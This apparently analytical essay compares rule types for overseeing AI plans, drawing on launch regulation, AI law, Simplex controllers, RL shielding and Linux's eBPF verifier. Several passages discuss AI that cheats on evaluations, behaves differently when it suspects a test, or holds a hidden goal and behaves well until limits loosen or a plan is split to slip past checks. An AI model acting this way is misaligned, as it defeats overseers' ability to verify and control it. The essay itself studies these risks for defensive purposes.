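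Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance standards work only if the regulator can verify firms' actual performance, but he doesn't think governments should give them up. A prescriptive rule would not obviously have done better in Volkswagen's case, since a car can carry every required filter and still have software that switches the filters off. Instead of prescribing equipment, the EPA told carmakers a week after its announcement that it would also test cars under conditions it wouldn't disclose beforehand, which resembles Gillen's held-out conditions for plans.

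### Rocket launches under Part 450

The FAA has also moved towards performance-based rules for rocket launches. Its older rules for single-use rockets set out detailed procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA came to see them as too prescriptive and often obsolete, but it thought its looser rules for reusable rockets were too vague. In March 2021 it began replacing both with a single set, called Part 450. Operators must keep the risk to the public below set limits, such as the casualty limit described earlier, and can propose their own ways of showing that they do.

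Part 450 still contains all three kinds of rule. The casualty limits are performance-based, and the requirement to run a system safety programme is management-based. Some rules are prescriptive, such as the one specifying the kind of simulation operators must use to model a rocket's path.

Most of the criticism since has been about delay. By June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 and refused one, and two of the eight had taken longer than the 180 days the law allows. Those times exclude consultations before an application, which some companies say last months or years. The FAA attributed the delays to difficult or incomplete applications for new vehicles and expected to get faster. It had licensed Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in 114 days.

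The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), which the FAA set up to review the rules, was harsher. It wrote that Part 450 was meant to streamline licensing but that its implementation had "failed to achieve this purpose". The FAA publishes guidance on methods it will accept, and operators may use others, but the committee says a new method faces so much extra review that the guidance works like a prescriptive rule. The committee based its findings on the experience of applicants, who have an interest in lighter regulation. But there is independent reason to expect the problem, because a reviewer who can't tell whether a new method is sound will prefer a familiar one, whatever the rule allows. In 2023 an FAA advisory group reported that the agency lacked the expertise to assess new methods and was asking operators for more detail to make up for it.

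Flexible rules also take up the regulator's time. According to FAA figures in The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026), six changes to one licence took 10,747 hours of staff time. They averaged about 1,790 hours each, or most of a year's work for one person. Thirteen changes to another licence averaged about 527 hours each.

The FAA moved all licensing to Part 450 in March 2026 (FAA, 2026). By then, according to FAA figures, it had issued 14 licences under the new rules. It proposed five amendments in October and three more in November, but none is in force yet. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul in 2027.

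Even a numerical result is hard to state clearly, as one of the November proposals shows. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) explains that, if a rocket leaves its planned path, the expected number of casualties must be at most 0.01. Some applicants thought this required two calculations, one for flights that the operator aborts and one for flights that stray beyond the limits of a useful mission, while others made only one. The new wording would require a single average for each type of failure.

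Whether a rocket passes can depend on whether the possible outcomes of a failure are assessed separately or averaged. Suppose that after a certain failure the operator aborts 90% of flights, with 0.002 expected casualties each, and the other 10% stray, with 0.05 each. Assessed separately, the stray flights have five times the limit of 0.01. The average, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068, which passes.

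Another proposal concerns spacecraft that fall out of orbit on their own. Operators would no longer have to calculate expected casualties if they could show that the craft would break into pieces too small and scattered for one event to injure several people. This physical condition is easier to establish than a forecast of harm. The FAA would still have to show that the condition is good enough, but only once for all operators.

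### Tools and rivers

Suppose the agency wants to protect a river that runs through the crop programme's region. It could tell the planner to use only the tools on an approved list, or to leave the river's chemistry unchanged.

A clerk can check the first rule before approving the plan by comparing its tools with the list. The answer doesn't depend on soil, weather or biology. A monitor can then block any other tool during the programme.

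To check the second rule in advance, the agency would have to predict what the treatments do in the soil, how much rain will fall and what will wash into the water, and it lacks the knowledge to do so. After the programme starts, the agency can measure the river without that knowledge, but by then the damage may have happened. If the treatments reach the river through groundwater, the change may not show up until years after the planner has finished, as with New Zealand's walls.

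The agency also has to say what "unchanged" means. If nitrate in the river normally varies between 2 and 6 milligrams per litre, a single reading of 5 doesn't show a change, but a rise in the yearly average from 3 to 5 would matter. The agency needs records from before the programme, a list of substances to measure and a limit for each. It should choose its sampling days at random. If inspectors always come on the first Monday of the month, a planner can avoid detection by scheduling the worst treatments for the day after.

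The approved list has a different weakness. It sets no limit on harm to the river, so it protects the water only if somebody has already worked out that those tools, used in any way the rule permits, can't do much harm. Building authorities could set a thickness for brick walls because people had seen many brick walls in fires, but nobody has that kind of experience with a new organism. A rule about means lets the reviewer avoid making a prediction, but the person who wrote the rule had to make one. That prediction may be wrong if a plan works in a way the rule's writer never considered.

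The agency can also write some rules about results so that it can check them early. The fire test, for example, burns one sample wall, which is cheap and takes an hour. The agency could similarly put treated soil in a tank, run water through it and measure what comes out. It could then treat one field beside a small stream and continue only if the stream stays within the limits. This works for effects that appear quickly and don't depend on scale. Where an effect would be slow or permanent, the agency should restrict the means, even though this will sometimes lead it to reject a better plan.

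A management-based rule would require a plan to protect the river, with named staff, sampling dates and instructions for what to do if the water changes. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning seems to favour such a rule, because AI plans differ and their results are hard to measure in advance. But their argument depends on giving the work to the party that knows most about the dangers, which here is the planner, and the planner may have a hidden goal. The agency could use the planner's suggestions, but it should choose the conditions itself, for example with STPA, and make its own staff responsible for them.

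### What kind of rules govern AI now?

People who write rules for AI developers have disagreed over the same choice. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses it, but classifies requirements by how specific they are. A *principle* might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, which is a result stated too vaguely to measure. A *rule*, in the paper's sense, might prescribe means by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol.

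Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour to require, but they cost more to enforce. After applying this comparison to nine safety practices, including testing models and protecting them from theft, they recommend starting with principles under close supervision and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. The advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them.

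The launch rules suggest that the expertise is the difficult part. A regulator that adopts flexible requirements before it can judge what developers send it may approve whatever looks familiar or is well written. Coglianese himself favours management-based rules for AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed barriers, so regulators should make firms manage their own risks and supervise how they do it.

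The two most prominent sets of rules for advanced AI mostly take this approach. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines from August 2026.

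| Requirement | Where it appears | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | SB 53 | Management-based |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | SB 53 | Prescriptive |
| Define levels of risk, assess the model against them and decide whether the risk is acceptable | EU code | Management-based |
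| Make web crawlers obey a site's robots.txt file, which says what they may collect | EU code | Prescriptive |

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and its own safeguards. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a developer's promises without deciding what they should be, but a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. The EU code leaves less to the company. Developers of the most capable models must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They still set the levels of acceptable risk themselves, but the Commission can question their choices.

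Neither document sets a limit comparable to the launch rules' limit on expected casualties. Such a limit needs a test that people trust, and the tests for AI are not yet good enough. For example, cheating kept METR from getting a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and a good score could then be as poor a guide to its normal behavior as Volkswagen's emissions test results were to its cars' pollution on the road.

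Both sets of rules also cover developers and their models, not individual plans. If the crop agency's planner came from a company covered by SB 53, the agency could read the company's framework and check whether the company had reported any incidents to the state. The agency would still have to write its own rule for the river.

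## Do strict constraints leave room for useful plans?

The agency could protect its river completely by rejecting every plan, but then the crop disease would continue. Less extreme constraints that are still strict enough to exclude every disaster may also exclude every useful plan, and an exception that lets useful plans through may also let through harmful ones.

The crop programme shows this because its purpose is a lasting change. If the agency required every species in the region to survive, the rule would protect the wild plants, but also the microbe that causes the disease. The agency could exempt the microbe, but a plan might also need to remove a worthless weed that harbours it. If the agency instead exempted anything necessary to end the disease, the planner could destroy every wild plant that carries the microbe. To allow the weed's removal while still protecting valuable plants,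 the agency would need to know which plants matter and why.

### Large effects and unexpected solutions

Many of the most valuable plans have large, permanent effects. The campaign against smallpox recruited large numbers of vaccinators and aimed to rid the whole world of the disease permanently. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but the campaign would have failed the constraints on reversibility, new agents and reach.

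Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI system do useful things, though he says he hasn't proved this. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, largely agreed that a measure can't be both useful and neutral about values. If they are right, somebody has to decide which consequences to allow, as with the cancer cure.

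Inventive plans are also a problem, because the people who write the rules can't anticipate them. A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* saw no principled difference between exploiting a goal and solving it cleverly, and concluded that blocking exploits would inevitably block some clever solutions. They called this loss of usefulness an "alignment tax" and thought it might be worth accepting. Gillen replied that conditions people actually want don't cause this loss.

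The commenter then distinguished conditions by why people add them. A condition that describes what somebody expects a solution to look like can exclude unexpected solutions, but one that only restates what people want, as far as they can tell, does no harm. In the crop programme, people want the bees to survive, but they only expect contractors to use sprayers. A planner that ended the disease by changing the sowing date would break the condition "contractors use sprayers" without harming anyone.

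The two kinds can overlap. Gillen both expects and wants coffee-making to be quiet. Another commenter described an AI agent in the game Minecraft that was asked to collect wood and took it from somebody's house. A rule against damaging the house would have prevented this with no downside for anyone, though Gillen suspected that the agent had failed to recognise the house.

Gillen's answer seems right, but it is less helpful to a reviewer who can't follow the plan. The agency wants a clean river but can't check in advance whether a plan will produce one, so it checks the plan against a list of approved tools. Because that list describes how the agency expects a good plan to work, it may exclude inventive plans, as the easiest conditions to check often do.

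### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers have found ways to use complex components that they can't verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of two programs for sorting a list, a fast one that nobody has proved correct and Bubble Sort, which is slow but verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

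The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does. The check reduces usefulness very little because a sorted list only needs to have the same items in the right order. Passing the check proves that the answer is acceptable, which meeting a necessary condition alone can't do.

Aircraft controls are harder to check, because a computer may be unable to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* instead checks whether the aircraft would remain in a state it can recover from. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, a simple verified controller serves as a fallback, and a decision module switches between them. The module rejects any command that might make the aircraft unstable and allows the rest.

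The switch has to happen before recovery becomes impossible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which bases a safety margin on how fast the system can change and the time until the next check. The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

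Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and optimised for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the Boeing 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This gives up any advantage the normal controller might have outside that range.

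This approach can also work against a hostile controller. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to a controller infected with malware. It describes an earlier version of Simplex that runs the fallback and the decision module on a separate processor. The separation matters because the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017).

To use Simplex, the crop agency would need a fallback that works and a known point for switching to it. A trial with short-lived sterile organisms could have both, since the agency could stop the releases and wait for the organisms to die. If the organisms can breed, stopping the releases is not a fallback because they could keep spreading, and nobody knows how many fields the agency could still clear.

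### Shielding: blocking only unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. A program called a *shield* either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns.

In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in between 1 and 2 litres each second, and the outflow may be zero. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, raising 93 litres to 99.

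Opening the valve at 95 litres might have been safe, because the inflow could have been only 1 litre a second. The shield blocks it because its model also allows for the higher rate. If engineers established that the inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, the shield could give the agent more freedom without increasing the risk. It could allow the valve to open at up to 96 litres, and the final level would still be no higher than 99.

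Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, according to its model, the action could lead to a violation. They tested shields in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Result with the shield |
|---|---|
| Robots in grid worlds | Avoided safety violations and tended to learn faster |
| Car driving round a block | Learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
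| Submarine game | Scored about the same without breaking the safety rules |
| Water tank | Reached the best policy sooner |

Results still depended on how the shielded agent was designed. In one grid world, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for corrected ones found the best route.

These results are encouraging, but safety and success mostly went together in these tasks. A car that crashes has to start again, so preventing crashes also helps it drive round the block. SOTERIA's higher success rates on customer service tasks may have a similar explanation, since its feedback identified missing steps. In the crop programme, safety and success conflict because the agency wants the permanent change that a strict rule would forbid.

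Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that somebody must have at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically, so that users don't have to write or inspect it. However, it gets the model from a simulation whose rules are already in the software, and the crop agency has no such simulation of its region.

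### How Linux admits unknown programs

Linux applies strict checks to unfamiliar programs in many large computer systems. Its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, controls memory and hardware, so a faulty program running inside it can crash the whole machine. Since 2014, eBPF has let users add their own programs to the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A *verifier* examines each program before it can run.

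According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024), the verifier requires a program, among other things, to use only permitted memory, finish running, and release any resources it takes. The verifier doesn't check what the program is for. The paper's example program discards all incoming traffic of one common type, which could be useful on one server and disastrous on another.

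The verifier first maps the possible jumps between instructions and rejects programs with endless loops or instructions that can never run. It then simulates the program one instruction at a time, recording the range of values each variable could have. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a number between 10 and 30. If the program tests whether the number is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path where the number is 10 to 20 and another where it is 21 to 30.

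Suppose the program then uses the number to choose a position in a block of memory with positions 0 to 24. The first path is safe, but the second could reach position 30, so the verifier rejects the program. The programmer can fix this by adding a test that stops the program if the number is above 24.

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it finishes, so the verifier rejects any program that requires it to examine too many instructions. It saves work by skipping the rest of a path when it reaches a situation equivalent to one it has already approved. Some of its rules are deliberately crude. For example, it lets a program hold only one lock at a time, because two programs can get stuck if each holds a lock that the other needs. This rule also excludes programs that could safely hold two.

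### Safe programs rejected and unsafe ones admitted

The verifier also rejects some safe programs because of how a compiler translated them. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a three-line program that reads a number, adds one and keeps the last binary digit. The source code is correct, but after one translation, the verifier treats a value as an ordinary number where it requires a memory address, and rejects the program. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that programmers often have to modify their programs repeatedly before the verifier accepts them.

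Rejecting a safe program can also cause harm. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes an outage involving Cilium, which enforces network rules. After a machine restarted, the eBPF verifier rejected valid Cilium programs, and an entire cluster of computers lost its network connections.

The outage came from a class of faults that persisted for more than three years. In a simple case, the verifier has determined that a number is exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The "yes" path can never run, but an older version of the verifier analyzed it anyway and calculated a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then reset the range to include every possible value and continued. Code on the impossible path could then look unsafe, and the verifier would reject the program.

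Vishwanathan and colleagues fixed this by checking, before following a path, whether any value fits all the limits the verifier has recorded for a variable. The check added 1.48% to the verifier's work on average. A proof that a checker won't miss unsafe programs doesn't guarantee that it will accept safe ones. Earlier researchers had proved that the verifier tracks every value a variable could really have, but their proof didn't cover impossible paths.

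The verifier can also make the opposite mistake, and has: if it calculates too narrow a range, it can approve a program that reads or changes memory outside its limits. At a hacking contest in 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul used such a fault to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary user account. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that automatically checks the verifier's range calculations and has helped developers repair some of them. *SafeBPF* (2024) proposes a second layer of protection in case the verifier is wrong. The crop agency could likewise lock up its stock of the organism after approving a plan.

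### Ways to loosen a constraint

Linux originally limited eBPF programs to 4,096 instructions and rejected all loops. In 2019 it raised the limit to a million instructions for privileged users and began accepting loops that the verifier could show would end. Programs still had to finish and stay within their memory, but the verifier now did more work to check that they did.

Developers are now trying to shift some of that work to the program's author. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), one approach keeps the existing verifier but lets software outside the kernel supply proofs when the verifier's own analysis is too imprecise. As with proof-carrying code, the kernel doesn't have to trust the author. When available, this is the best way to allow more plans, because it leaves the required level of safety unchanged. For the crop programme, the equivalent would be independent evidence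 that the organism can't survive in wild plants.

A *named exception* permits something specific that the general rule forbids. For example, Linux lets tracing programs, which record what the system is doing, read memory that other programs can't, but only users with administrator rights can load them. The agency could likewise let the planner eliminate one named microbe while protecting every other species. This leaves fewer gaps than exempting anything that helps cure the disease. But the agency would still have to know what else depends on that microbe, and a long list of exceptions could leave little of the original rule.

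Another option is to raise a limit in stages after seeing results, as the earlier rule did by capping treated fields at twice the number already cleared. This works well for common problems, but the results provide weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the organism escapes from each field independently with the same probability. If none of the first eight fields has an escape, that probability could still be as high as 31%, since at that rate eight fields would all avoid an escape about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). After forty fields without an escape, it could still be about 7%.

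The calculation also assumes that the later fields resemble the earlier ones. A planner with a hidden goal could behave well until the limit was high enough to be useful for that goal. If a single escape is permanent, the agency can't learn from it and try again.

A planner can also divide a large plan into several smaller ones. Programmers using eBPF do this with *tail calls*, in which one program passes control to another that the verifier has checked separately. eBPF Docs calls this a popular way around the limit on complexity. The separate checks are enough for memory safety, because if every part stays within its memory, so does the whole. But running time adds up across the parts, so Linux also limits how many tail calls can follow one another.

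The same test applies to the crop programme. If each of forty one-field plans keeps its releases five kilometres from the border, all forty together will too. But they could still use up the last of the old seed between them, as in the earlier example. The agency can safely divide a plan only if the harm doesn't add up across the parts, or if it also checks the total.

### Tasks that fit strict limits

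Strict constraints suit tasks whose results a reviewer can check before anyone acts on them, such as sorting a list or proving a theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly. They also suit design work, because a drawing of a greenhouse has little effect until somebody builds it, and engineers can test parts of it first. Reversible trials are suitable if the reviewer has tested how to undo them and knows when that stops working.

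The crop agency could therefore divide the planner's work by how much each part depends on the outside world.

| Task | Does it fit strict limits? |
|---|---|
| Prove that the payment rules keep the programme within budget | Yes, because a program can check the proof |
| Design a sealed greenhouse | Yes, if engineers test the design before using it |
| Test a short-lived sterile organism in one field | Yes, if independent tests confirm its lifespan and sterility |
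| Release a breeding organism in forty fields | No, because the agency may be unable to remove it |
| Persuade the ministry to change its seed policy | No, because the effect depends on what other people do |

The first three tasks could complete much of the scientific work and might reveal a cure that needs no breeding organism. They could also show that only a breeding organism will work. A reviewer who insists on reversibility would then have to reject the release and leave the disease in place. To approve the release, the agency would have to make an exception for a permanent change, and it would need someone other than the planner to explain what that change is likely to do.
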